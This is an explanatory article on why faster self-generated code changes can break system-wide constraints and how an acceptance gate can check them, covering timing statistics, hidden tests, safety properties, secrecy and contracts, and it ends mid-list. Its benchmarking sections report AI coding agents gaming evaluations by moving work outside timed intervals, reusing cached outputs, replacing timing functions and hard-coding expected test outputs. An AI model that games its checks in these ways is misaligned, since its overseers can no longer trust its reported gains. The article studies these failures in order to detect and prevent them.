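# Why a faster self-generated code change can break system-wide constraints, and how to check one before accepting it

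## The decision: a better score and the constraints it leaves out

A self-generated change is a code change that a software system, rather than a person, makes to its own code or to other code. Most such changes have a narrow aim. For example, a tool takes one function, proposes a faster version, times both and keeps the faster one if it passes the project's tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The quantity the tool is meant to improve, here the function's running time, is the local objective. The current version is the incumbent, and the procedure for deciding whether the proposal replaces it is the acceptance gate.

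A running system also has to meet requirements that apply to the whole system rather than to any single function. An online bank must refuse a user whose access has ended, and a brake controller must respond before its deadline. Each of these is a global constraint, which every accepted change must preserve. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of how coding agents handle constraints, includes the example of keeping memory use below 256 MB per request. A change causes a regression if it breaks a property the incumbent had. A gate that checks only running time and tests can accept such a change even when the speed gain is real and every test passes.

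### Who writes the changes

For decades, compilers have rewritten code to make it run faster. As a compiler translates a program into machine instructions, it rearranges the operations, following rules that preserve the behaviour the programming language defines.

Evolutionary search works by trial instead. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent as a combination of a task, an evaluator that can run candidate programs, an archive of those programs, one or more large language models (LLMs) that write variations on them, and a search procedure that picks which programs to use in the next round. A prominent example is AlphaEvolve, built by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve had run in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's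 worldwide computing resources.

LLM agents also work on ordinary software projects, where they read the code, edit it, run the tests and submit the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That is one AI developer's count of its own code, so it is a poor guide to the industry average. Some agents even edit the software they run on.

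### What the gate should decide, and what it computes

Let $c$ be a candidate program, $f(c)$ its cost (running time, say) and $S(c)$ the whole system with $c$ installed in it. Let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be the global constraints, each of which is either true or false of the running system. The person responsible for the system wants to solve a constrained optimization problem:

$$\text{minimise } f(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(S(c)) \text{ is true for every } i = 1, \dots, m$$

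For a single proposal $c$ and the current version $c_0$, the rule is to accept $c$ if $f(c) < f(c_0)$ and every $g_i(S(c))$ is true, and otherwise keep $c_0$. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-branch form for adopting changes to an agent, with the old configuration as the default. Its equation does not specify what a change must satisfy to be "accepted", and gates differ mostly in that requirement.

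If the incumbent already breaks a constraint, as real systems often do, the rule would reject even an improvement unrelated to that fault. A more workable rule is that every constraint that holds for $S(c_0)$ must also hold for $S(c)$. This prevents regressions but allows existing faults to remain.

Now compare what a typical gate computes. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *ParEVO*, describe an evolutionary agent that writes parallel programs, which split their work across many processor cores. It gives each candidate a fitness:

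$$\text{fitness}(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \text{ fails compilation or tests} \\ \dfrac{1}{T(c) + \varepsilon} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T(c)$ is the running time and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The agent keeps an archive of programs sorted by length and by how much they differ from one another, and a new program replaces an existing one only if its fitness is strictly higher. Each candidate runs five times on graphs with on the order of 10 million vertices, because parallel bugs may show up only under some orderings of events. A timeout or an inconsistent output sets the candidate's fitness to 0.

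The formula includes only $f$ and a finite set of tests on $c$, so it omits $S$ and any $g_i$ that the tests do not exercise. This may be nearly enough for a stand-alone graph algorithm, since little surrounds the program. It is not enough when someone installs the program in a larger system, and Yang and colleagues recommend human oversight for mission-critical uses.

Other systems also use a score to decide whether to accept a change. In *EvoViM* (2026), which evolves the programs of visual agents, a candidate must first pass code checks. It then plays one episode on each of two development seeds, which are fixed starting conditions, and replaces its parent if its mean score is higher. If the scores tie, the candidate must succeed on both seeds and use fewer steps or tokens without using more of the other. AlphaEvolve's user supplies the evaluator, and Google Cloud describes better performance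 on that evaluator as the test for new code.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents: From Digital Programs to Physical-World Intelligence* (2026), a different work from the survey by Zhou and colleagues with the same main title, proposes a fuller gate. The gate accepts a candidate only if it meets separate conditions on improvement, safety, provenance and compatibility. The evidence must come from an evaluator independent of the model that proposed the change. This gate is closer to the constrained problem, but it still covers only the constraints that somebody wrote into it.

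### A cached permission check

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests from one user. For each request, it calls a permission service to check whether the user may act, which takes 8 ms, and then performs the action, which takes 2 ms. The batch takes 1,000 × (8 + 2) ms, or 10 s.

A coding agent proposes caching, which means asking once, storing the answer and reusing it for the other 999 requests. The batch now takes 8 + 1,000 × 2 = 2,008 ms, or 2.008 s. That is almost five times as fast, and a fivefold speedup is the most possible because the actions alone take 2 s. Under the *ParEVO* formula, ignoring $\varepsilon$, the fitness rises from 0.1 to 0.498. The two versions perform the same actions in every test where the permission stays the same throughout, and the gate accepts the change.

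Later, an administrator revokes the user's permission after request 400. The old version would have refused the remaining 600 requests, but the new version performs them all without authorization. The measured speed gain and the test results were still accurate.

### Four reasons for the gap

The score measures running time, not whether an action was allowed. Enforcing a constraint usually takes time, so removing the enforcement usually improves the score. In this case, the agent gained all 7.992 s by removing 999 checks. Adding security tests to the score only partly fixes this. BaxBench, a benchmark of generated server programs, runs security tests, but *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) points out that each scenario has only one to four of them and that protections against other weaknesses don't change the score.

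Whether the cached version is acceptable depends on other components. It is harmless if the organisation changes permissions only at night, between batches, but it is a security hole if an administrator can revoke access at any moment. The candidate $c$ is the same in both cases but $S(c)$ differs, which is why the constraints in the formal statement apply to $S(c)$. A reviewer who sees only the changed function cannot tell which case applies, however carefully they read it.

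The constraint covers cases that the tests do not, because "a passing test checks only selected behavior", as Zhou and colleagues put it. In the permission example, even an authorization test can miss the fault. If the test sends a batch from a user without permission, the cached version correctly refuses it, because its one check at the start finds no permission. Only a test that withdraws permission partway through the batch exposes the fault. Without that withdrawal, the cached version would pass even with a million requests.

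Whether the change meets the constraint depends on an assumption that can later become false. In the earlier example, if the gate established that the organisation changes permissions only at night, accepting the cache was correct. Six months later, another team adds a button that revokes access at once. The system violates its authorization constraint from that day, although nobody has edited the cached code, and no gate examines it again. Compilers avoid this problem because they may not drop repeated calls to an outside service, which could return a new answer each time, unless a programmer has marked the call as one whose result depends only on its inputs. An LLM agent works under no such rule. It can adopt the assumption without stating it, and unless the agent or a reviewer writes it down, the team that adds the button has no way of knowing about it.

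### How often researchers measure anything else

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies, from July 2021 to October 2026, of techniques for making LLM-written code more readable and maintainable, more efficient or more secure. Only 70 of them (11%) measured any of these qualities other than the one the technique was meant to improve, while 526 measured correctness. So the usual published evidence, like the typical gate, consists of a target score and often a set of tests.

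Kadam recorded 561 results in which a technique improved its target, but correctness also improved in only 257 of them. Correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in 143 and was not reported in the other 161. For example, a technique called AutoSafeCoder reduced the warnings from a security scanner, but the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt fell from 0.9085 to 0.8780.

These counts need some caution because Kadam is the sole author, an LLM extracted the data under his review, and a second coder disagreed with the extraction on 20.9% of the entries for the direction of an effect. But the main finding would hold even if the count of 70 had errors at that rate and every error had missed a measurement, since the share would rise only to about 30%. The review's scope is a more serious limit here. It leaves out reliability and compatibility, so it doesn't show how many studies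 checked a deadline or tested the code under overload, though the number is probably small.

The neglect matters because working code often falls short on unmeasured qualities such as security. In the same review, exploits succeeded against about half of the correct BaxBench programs, and leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark that uses real code repositories.

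### Human changes have the same gap

None of the four reasons depends on who wrote the code. A programmer under pressure to speed up a slow service could write the same permission cache, and a colleague could approve it after seeing the tests pass. Human developers often introduce vulnerabilities. In a study that Kadam surveys, Asare and colleagues took places where people had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ programs and gave the same starting points to Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix. It produced vulnerable code less consistently than the human developers had, but this is a weak basis for ranking the two, because the researchers chose those places because a person had introduced a vulnerability there.

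Automation changes the conditions a gate works under, most plainly by increasing the volume of changes. Suppose a gate lets through one harmful change in every thousand. A team that merges ten changes a week will merge a harmful one about once every two years, while a system that merges a thousand a day will merge one about once a day. The gate's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, relying on someone to notice and fix each harmful change no longer works. There is some evidence of lasting drawbacks in practice. A study of open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, also in Kadam's survey, found a large but temporary rise in development speed and a persistent rise in code complexity and code-analysis warnings.

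How fast changes arrive matters separately from how many there are. Many constraints fail only when a rare event occurs, such as a mid-batch revocation, which might happen once a month. If new changes arrive every hour, hundreds of them may build on the cached version before the first revocation reveals the fault. Removing the cache then means reworking whatever relies on it.

The third difference is that the agent optimizes directly against the gate. A human programmer usually writes a version or two and has some idea of what the score is for. An evolutionary agent writes many versions, and in AlphaEvolve, as Google Cloud explains, the evaluation scores feed the next round of proposals. The search can therefore find and exploit any gap between the score and the real requirement. For example, in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians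 asked AlphaEvolve for a function that would track progress through a geometric procedure. In early runs the function relied on signals that merely changed with time, such as a count of the objects created so far. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports candidates that got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, which prevents the crudest form of cheating, but evidently it can still exploit flaws in that function.

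However, the harm can occur without any trick. A more careful version of the permission cache repeats the check every 100 requests. It makes ten checks and takes 2.08 s, still 4.8 times faster than the original, and at most 99 unauthorized actions can follow a revocation. An engineer might stop there if the system can tolerate that delay in enforcing a revocation. A search that accepts any strictly higher score goes on to the version that never repeats the check, because it saves another 72 ms.

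## Checking that the measured gain is real

Whoever runs the acceptance gate should check that a self-generated change makes the code faster before checking what it might break. This usually takes little effort, and a change that brings no gain can be rejected without further work. Engineers express the gain as a speedup, the old running time divided by the new one, so a program that goes from 10 s to 5 s has a speedup of 2×. The figure applies only to the code, inputs and machine tested, and a large speedup of a single function may make the whole system only slightly faster.

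### What a faster function does for the whole

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect. If a function takes a fraction $p$ of the total time and a change makes it $s$ times as fast, the speedup of the whole is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a web request takes 100 ms and spends 5 ms of that in one function. If a change makes the function ten times faster, the function takes 0.5 ms and the request takes 95.5 ms. The request is then 4.5% shorter, an overall speedup of about 1.05×. Even deleting the function would save only 5%. The permission check in the caching example took 80% of each request, so removing it could bring almost a fivefold gain.

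The law assumes that everything else takes as long as before. But a faster function can slow other functions, for instance by pushing their data out of the processor's fast memory, so the prediction needs to be checked against a measurement of the whole system. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) made such measurements in *RealisticTritonBench* for GPU kernels, the small programs that do most of the arithmetic in AI systems on graphics processors. They took 31 tasks from changes that developers had merged into AI frameworks such as PyTorch, had language models write the kernels, and ran the results inside the original frameworks. The average end-to-end speedup was about 1×, which means almost no gain.

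### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

The same program's running time varies between runs because the machine heats up, other programs use its resources, and data is already loaded on a second run. A gate that times each version only once may therefore accept a change that isn't faster but happened to get a quick run.

Take the 100 ms request again. An engineer runs the old and new versions in ten pairs and finds the new one faster by 4.5 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 8 ms across the pairs. For an average difference $\bar{d}$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ pairs, the 95% confidence interval is

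$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is a standard multiplier, about 2.26 for ten pairs. The method captures the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. Here it gives 4.5 ± 5.7 ms, anything from a loss of 1.2 ms to a gain of 10.2 ms, so ten pairs cannot show that the change helps. With 100 pairs and the same average and spread, the interval narrows to between 2.9 and 6.1 ms, which excludes zero. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent of one another, which fails if the machine slows down during the session.

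In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster GPU kernels, using the measured speedup as its reward. Noisy timings disrupted the training, so they ran each test on its own GPU for 30 minutes per candidate, running the old and new kernels in random order in every round. They then split the measurements into seven groups, discarded the result if the group averages disagreed too much, and otherwise took the median of those averages. They accepted a speedup above 3×, or more than double the previous best, only if they could reproduce it to within 10% on a second GPU.

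Automated search makes it more likely that a measured gain is due to luck. If an agent proposes 1,000 changes that don't affect speed, about 25 of them will still have a 95% confidence interval that includes only speedups. A search that keeps the highest-scoring change tends to pick one of these. Timing that change again and judging it only on the new runs corrects for this.

How researchers summarise many speedups also matters. Li and colleagues reported a mean speedup of 3.12× over 250 kernels but a median of 1.42×, because a few very large speedups, including one of 120×, raised the mean. For the same system, the median fell to 1.20× against a stronger baseline that reduces the overhead of launching work on the GPU, and it was 1.18× against the original baseline on an older consumer GPU.

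### Inputs and workloads the search has not seen

A change can also be faster only on the inputs that the agent used while writing it. The GSO benchmark guards against this. Each of its 102 tasks asks an agent to speed up a real Python project and provides one example script, but GSO times the change on hidden tests that use the same function in other ways. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, examined the seven GSO tasks on which a rival agent had beaten theirs. On three of them, their agent's changes ran fast on the example script but did less well on the hidden tests.

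The mix of test inputs can matter as much as whether the agent has seen them before. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of 1,101× for a kernel that picks out the 2,048 most relevant entries in a text. In 69 of the 128 test workloads, no text had more than 2,048 entries, so the kernel could return them all without scoring any, and it reached speedups of up to 5,366×. On the other 59, which included longer texts, speedups ranged from 107× to 756×. The shortcut is legitimate, but the speedup for a service that handles mostly long documents should fall in the lower range. The best test workload for a gate is a sample of recorded production traffic that the agent has never seen, with inputs in their real proportions.

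### When the gain does not exist

Benchmark exploitation means raising a measured score without doing the work the score was meant to measure. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) saw it often when they ran an optimizing agent on 235 GPU tasks at Nvidia, and they sort the cases into three types.

Some kernels moved work outside the timed interval. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, and a timer may measure only one of them. If the code sends its calculation to another queue, the timer stops while the calculation is still running. Li and colleagues found this trick in 82 of their 250 kernels at an early stage, when the apparent overall speedup was 18×. They changed the timer to wait for every queue. Lin and colleagues forbid extra queues and check for extra threads, which also rules out some legitimate designs.

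Other kernels reused stored outputs. Benchmarks repeat a calculation many times to average out noise, so code can compute the answer once and return the stored copy afterwards. Luo and colleagues saw apparent speedups above 1,000× this way because their benchmark kept its inputs at the same memory addresses, which let the code detect repeated inputs. A benchmark can counter this by supplying fresh copies at new addresses for each run and checking correctness on several random inputs. A related trick is to return a placeholder that does the calculation only when the correctness check reads it, after timing has ended. To block this, the benchmark must accept only ordinary, fully computed outputs.

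A third group altered the measuring environment, for example by replacing the timing function with one that returned smaller numbers. Lin and colleagues check before and after each run that the critical functions have not been replaced, and run each submission in a separate process. Luo and colleagues let agents edit only the kernel, keeping the benchmark, data and reference program fixed. The problem is larger with agents that can rewrite their own evaluation.

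It also helps to know how fast the hardware could possibly go. A calculation cannot finish sooner than the chip can do the arithmetic or move the data:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

Lin and colleagues put this hardware limit at 0.06 ms for one kernel. A reported time of 0.01 ms would point to an exploit or a mistake in the limit. They treat such a result as grounds for an audit, since their method considers only array sizes and misses legitimate shortcuts that depend on the arrays' values. A time below the hardware limit is a better warning sign than a large speedup alone, because Luo and colleagues rejected results above 1,000× for one kernel but stand by 1,101× for another.

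### Public and private scores

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures exploitation by scoring each program twice. The agent sees a public score and tries to raise it, while the researchers keep a private score that is closer to what a user wants. An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, applies this method to performance. Its hacking rate is the share of tasks on which the public score improves and the private score does not. The hacking gap is the public improvement minus the private improvement, each relative to the baseline.

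On 43 tasks from KernelBench, a set of GPU problems, the public score was the speedup of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a whole AI model that used it. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, which covers tasks such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a few test cases and the private score used the full set. Zhao and colleagues ran each model they tested for 100 steps, three times per task.

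| Model | KernelBench: hacking rate | KernelBench: hacking gap | ALE-Bench: hacking rate | ALE-Bench: hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 0.765 | 43.3% ± 19.3 | 2.239 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 0.959 | 55.7% ± 5.8 | 1.843 |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 0.696 | 33.3% ± 13.1 | 0.827 |

On KernelBench, more search widened the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain, from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

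These rates probably overstate deliberate cheating. By Amdahl's law, making a kernel ten times as fast shortens training by only 0.9% if the kernel originally took 1% of the training time. Noise could easily hide that gain, and the study would then count the kernel as hacking. It also counts kernels that fail in the private test. Whether the cheating was deliberate matters little for a gate, since the promised gain is missing either way. The ALE-Bench figures come from ten problems and vary too much to rank the models, which all date from late 2025.

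The main SpecBench benchmark measures correctness instead of speed. Agents build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. Here the gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. In the most extreme case, an agent asked for a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had already produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but dropped it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

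Such tricks were rare. Most large gaps came from code that handled each feature separately and failed when a user combined features. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The worst gaps also grew with program size, by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

### Scores before and after correction

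Deng and colleagues show how much exploitation can inflate a published result. Their system, PerfAgent, uses a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, to give a coding agent a summary of the slow spots. It then tests each attempt and asks for further improvement, up to five times. They tested it on GSO and on SWE-fficiency-Lite, which has 100 similar tasks and times each change only on the script the agent already has. The table gives their July 2026 results as the percentage of tasks on which an agent's change was correct and reached at least 95% of a human expert's speedup, before and after removing changes flagged as exploits.

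| Agent and model | GSO: before | GSO: after | SWE-fficiency-Lite: before | SWE-fficiency-Lite: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 27 | 26 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 39 | 39 |
| PerfAgent, GPT-5.1 | 44.1 | 39.2 | 75 | 74 |
| OpenHands, Kimi-K2 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 26 | 22 |
| PerfAgent, Kimi-K2 | 10.8 | 5.9 | 46 | 32 |

With GPT-5.1, the correction is small and PerfAgent keeps a clear lead. With the open model Kimi-K2, the correction removes more than half of the OpenHands score on GSO and 14 points from PerfAgent's score on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Each figure comes from a single run, and one task is worth about one point, so differences of two or three points mean little.

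A simpler version of the system, which told the agent only how fast each attempt ran, scored 62% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. The score fell to 44% after the correction because 18 of the successful changes were exploits. Fourteen of those stored results or other data between calls, taking advantage of the benchmark running the same calculation many times in a loop. When Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment and timed only the first run, the agent scored 49% before correction and 46% after it, with three exploits. The corrected score had hardly changed, but most of the false gains were gone.

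### Three outcomes to keep apart

If a code change only looks faster because the timer misses some of its work, the gate should reject it. Someone should also fix the measurement, because the next search is likely to find the same flaw.

A gain that exists only on the measured workload is harder to judge. Caching a result is cheating if the benchmark repeats a calculation only to average out noise, but it is a sound optimization if real users keep making the same request. In the second case, timing only the first run would hide a real benefit. The decision depends on production traffic, so the gate needs data about it.

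Other changes bring a real gain but break something else, like the cached permission check. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. The largest group of these (259) computed with less numerical precision than the task required. Such code may well run faster, but its answers are less accurate. Huang and colleagues found that generated kernels preserved the accuracy of the surrounding AI model in only 47.65% of cases. More accurate timing measurements cannot detect this kind of damage, so separate checks on behaviour, security, deadlines and resource use are needed.

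### How far to trust hidden tests and model judges

Hidden tests catch only the kinds of errors their writers thought to test for. Claude's C Compiler, which an AI model wrote under human supervision, passes a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own held-out tests, it passed 83.3%. Most of the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected, and the standard suite contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that a small gap between visible and hidden test scores does not prove a program correct. Incorrect patches that pass every test are also a familiar problem in software repair.

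Hidden tests also need replacing from time to time, because if a gate uses the same ones to accept or reject thousands of proposals, the search gradually adapts to them, even if the agent never sees them. Showing the agent harder tests is not a dependable substitute. In SpecBench, this cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

The other common safeguard is a model judge, a language model that reads the code and looks for signs of exploitation. The evidence on judges is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite one benchmark, EvilGenie, on which judges detected exploitation better than held-out tests did. They also cite TRACE, a collection of 517 agent runs, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of exploits, though newer judges may do better. At that 63% rate, if detections were independent, a judge would miss at least one of five exploits about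 90% of the time. In practice, a judge will tend to catch or miss similar exploits together, which helps only if the agent mostly uses the kind the judge catches.

Judges can also miss exploits. Deng and colleagues list as an exploit one change in which the agent made the plotting library Matplotlib postpone a rotation until other code needed the result. Programmers often postpone work in this way, but the timed script never used the result, so the measurement left out the time the rotation would take. Deng and colleagues reviewed every flagged change by hand, which can correct false alarms but cannot reveal exploits that the detector missed. The corrected scores could therefore still be too high.

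Asking the agent to review its own search is even less dependable. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier study, a review after each new best score cut the hacking rate on KernelBench from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Hidden tests and judges miss different things, so a gate works best with both, along with fixed rules. Deng and colleagues found that the rule-based detector supplied with SWE-fficiency missed most stored results, which GSO's model judge caught. The detector was still useful because it could spot code that behaved differently while being timed. A judge that reads source code can also miss what a program contains. Lin and colleagues found submissions that carried ready-made machine code disguised as text, and they have a person inspect every program before it becomes a new baseline for the benchmark. A gate could require the same inspection only for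 changes that claim unusually large gains, to keep the number of human reviews manageable.

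## Writing down the constraints and choosing a check for each

A self-generated change with a confirmed speed gain must still satisfy every global constraint. A constraint such as "the service must be secure" is too vague to check, so whoever runs the acceptance gate must first restate each constraint precisely. The precise wording also narrows the choice of check. For example, a single run of the program can reveal a missed deadline, but a leaked secret may show only when someone compares two runs.

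### From a vague requirement to a checkable one

"Only authorized users may act" doesn't specify when the user must have permission. Under the definition of access control in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), the user must hold all the required rights in the state just before each operation, in every run. The cached permission check breaks this constraint at request 401, when the stored answer no longer matches the user's rights.

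An organisation that can tolerate a short delay before a revocation takes effect could write a looser constraint that lets a user act only if the service checked the permission during the last 100 requests, including the current one. The version that repeats the check every 100 requests satisfies this constraint, but the version that never repeats it fails at request 101. A test can therefore expose the fault without revoking a permission.

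"Respond quickly" is just as vague. Suppose 990 of 1,000 requests take 50 ms and the other ten take 5 s. The mean is 99.5 ms, well within a 1 s limit on the mean, even though ten users waited five times that limit. If those waits matter, the constraint should limit the time each response takes.

### Constraints that a single run can break

To define constraints exactly, computer scientists describe a run as a sequence of program states. A property is the set of acceptable runs, and a program has the property if all its runs are in that set. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put this formally. Let $\sigma$ be a run, treated as infinite by repeating the last state if the program stops, and let $\sigma_i$ be its first $i$ states. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

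$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. In other words, every run that breaks the property contains an identifiable point after which nothing can repair it.

One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. This small program obeys it:

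```
send("job started")
data = read_file("accounts.csv")
total = sum(data)
```

An agent might move the first line to the end so that the calculation starts sooner. The program still produces the same result, but it now breaks the rule, and one run is enough to show this. A runtime guard, which checks a program while it runs, could also prevent the violation. It only has to record whether the program has read a file and block network writes once it has.

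Some requirements can never fail at an identifiable point. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is one, because after any finite wait the answer might still come. Alpern and Schneider call these liveness properties. A gate can't wait forever, so in practice you add a time limit. "Every request gets an answer within 200 ms" is a safety property, and a test can catch a violation.

### Secrecy takes at least two runs

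The following function returns medical records:

```
def read(user, patient):
    if not permitted(user): return "denied"
    if patient not in records: return "not found"
    return records[patient]
```

Suppose an agent swaps the two `if` lines, so that a request for a missing record no longer waits for the permission service. The new version still satisfies the access rule, because it never returns a record without permission. But an outsider can now find out who is a patient, because the answer is "denied" for people with a record and "not found" for everyone else.

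No single run can reveal this leak. If Ada is a patient and an outsider asks for her record, the version that leaks and the version that doesn't both return "denied", so a passing run can't establish secrecy. A "not found" response doesn't prove a leak by itself either, since a program that returned it to every outsider would reveal nothing about who is a patient. To show the leak, a tester needs two runs in which the same outsider makes the same request, only the secret records differ, and the responses differ too.

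Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Formally it is a set of sets of runs, in effect a list of the acceptable systems. One form of secrecy, observational determinism, requires of a system with the set of runs $T$ that

$$\forall\, t, t' \in T:\quad t[0] =_L t'[0] \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'$$

Here $t[0]$ is the starting state of run $t$. The symbol $=_L$ means that an observer without clearance cannot tell two states apart, and $\approx_L$ means the same for two runs. If two runs start out looking the same to that observer, they must continue to look the same.

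A tester can search for violations by fixing everything the outsider controls, varying the secret and comparing the outputs. This covers only the pairs tried. To prove secrecy for all pairs, an engineer can use self-composition, which combines two copies of the program, with separate variables, into one larger program. The engineer then proves that if the public variables start equal in both copies, they end equal. This is an ordinary safety property of the larger program, so existing proof methods apply. Clarkson and Schneider extend the technique to any constraint that can be refuted with a fixed number $k$ of runs, using $k$ copies. The work grows quickly, because a program with a million states has a million million pairs of states.

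The technique doesn't cover every hyperproperty. It can't check a limit on the mean response time over all possible runs, because enough quick responses could always bring a high mean back down. This is another reason to limit the time of each response instead.

### A correct replacement can leak

Programmers often replace a component with one that meets the same specification but allows fewer possible runs. Computer scientists call this refinement. It preserves every requirement on single runs, because if all the original runs were acceptable, the remaining ones are too, but it doesn't always preserve secrecy.

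Suppose a specification permits a function to output either 0 or 1. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit $h$, with no rule about which. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the value of $h$. A replacement that always outputs $h$ still produces only outputs that the specification permits, so it passes a functional test against the specification, but anyone who sees the output learns the secret.

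Ordinary software can fail in the same way. Suppose a staff directory is allowed to list employees in any order, and the current version sorts them by name. A faster version skips the sort and passes tests that ignore order, but it lists employees in the order of the payroll table, from highest salary to lowest, which reveals how their pay ranks.

The leak is possible because the specification leaves a choice open and the secret can determine which option the program picks. Observational determinism prevents this by requiring that outsiders see no such variation, and Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement preserves this property. For the directory, the specification should require sorting by name. However, requiring observational determinism also rules out harmless shortcuts. Compilers also rely on choices left open when they rearrange code, which creates risks for programs that handle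 secrets.

A written constraint should also list what an observer can see. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026), a theory of when one part of a code-generating system can safely replace another, gives the example of two sorting programs. One returns a sorted copy of a list, and the other sorts the original list in place. An observer who sees only the returned value can't tell them apart, but one who also looks at the original list afterwards can. Priami therefore keeps evidence about function, resource use and information flow separate. A proof that two versions always return the same values doesn't show that they use the same amount of memory or keep the same information secret.

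### Secure parts can form an insecure system

Checking each component for leaks isn't enough either, because secure components can become insecure when connected, a problem McCullough (1988) raised in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. Bishop (2009), in *Lecture #16*, gives an example with three programs. A receiver reads a secret bit and has no output. Two senders, A and B, have no input. Each sends messages to the receiver through its own buffer and can write to a public channel, where A writes only 0 and B only 1. None of the programs can leak the secret alone, because the receiver has nowhere to write it and the senders never see it.

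Now suppose each buffer holds one message and a sender has to wait while its buffer is full. The system then runs as follows:

1. A and B each send a message, which fills both buffers.
2. Each tries to send a second message and has to wait.
3. The receiver reads the secret bit. If it is 0, the receiver takes the message from A's buffer, and if it is 1, from B's.
4. The sender whose buffer has just emptied sends its second message and then writes its digit to the public channel.

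The public channel now shows the secret bit. With unlimited buffers, the senders would never wait, and what they wrote would not depend on the receiver. So limiting the buffers to save memory could cause the leak without changing any of the three programs, and a reviewer who examined each program separately would find nothing wrong.

The leak depends on feedback, because a full buffer carries information from the receiver back to the sender. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders see, still holds when components are combined without feedback. A reviewer should therefore look closely at any change that adds a reply, a shared lock or a limited queue between components.

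Another approach is to require a stricter condition of each component. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes one, called restrictiveness, that carries over to the whole system. Strict conditions can reject harmless designs, though. Bishop points out that one of them, strong noninterference, rules out an obviously safe program that only copies public inputs to a secret output. Jif, the SPARK Examiner and several other common tools enforce a weaker condition. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that this condition can fail when two systems that satisfy it run in parallel. A clean result for each component is useful evidence, but someone still has to check the combined system.

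### Contracts and change impact analysis

A contract states what a component guarantees, provided that its surroundings meet stated assumptions. If $A$ stands for the assumptions and $G$ for the guarantee, a new version can safely replace the old one, as far as the contract goes, when

$$A_{\text{old}} \Rightarrow A_{\text{new}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (A_{\text{old}} \wedge G_{\text{new}}) \Rightarrow G_{\text{old}}$$

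The new version must work in every case where the old one worked, and must provide at least the same guarantees in those cases. The cached permission check fails the first requirement because it works only if permissions stay fixed during a batch, which the original didn't need. The change could still pass the gate, but only after someone had confirmed that permissions do stay fixed during a batch and recorded that assumption.

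Code often relies on behavior that nobody wrote into a contract. Suppose a function saves a record and returns after 30 ms, while a background process copies the record to a second database in 10 ms. The calling program then reads the second database and always finds the record. If an agent speeds up the function so that it returns after 3 ms, the caller reads the second database before the copy has arrived. The function still meets its contract, but its slowness had been hiding a fault elsewhere, and nobody had documented that anything depended on the delay.

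Change impact analysis is the search for everything a change might affect. A practical way to do it is to make two lists:

- **What the changed code needs:** the range of its inputs, values that must not change while it runs, memory, processor time, and particular versions of libraries.
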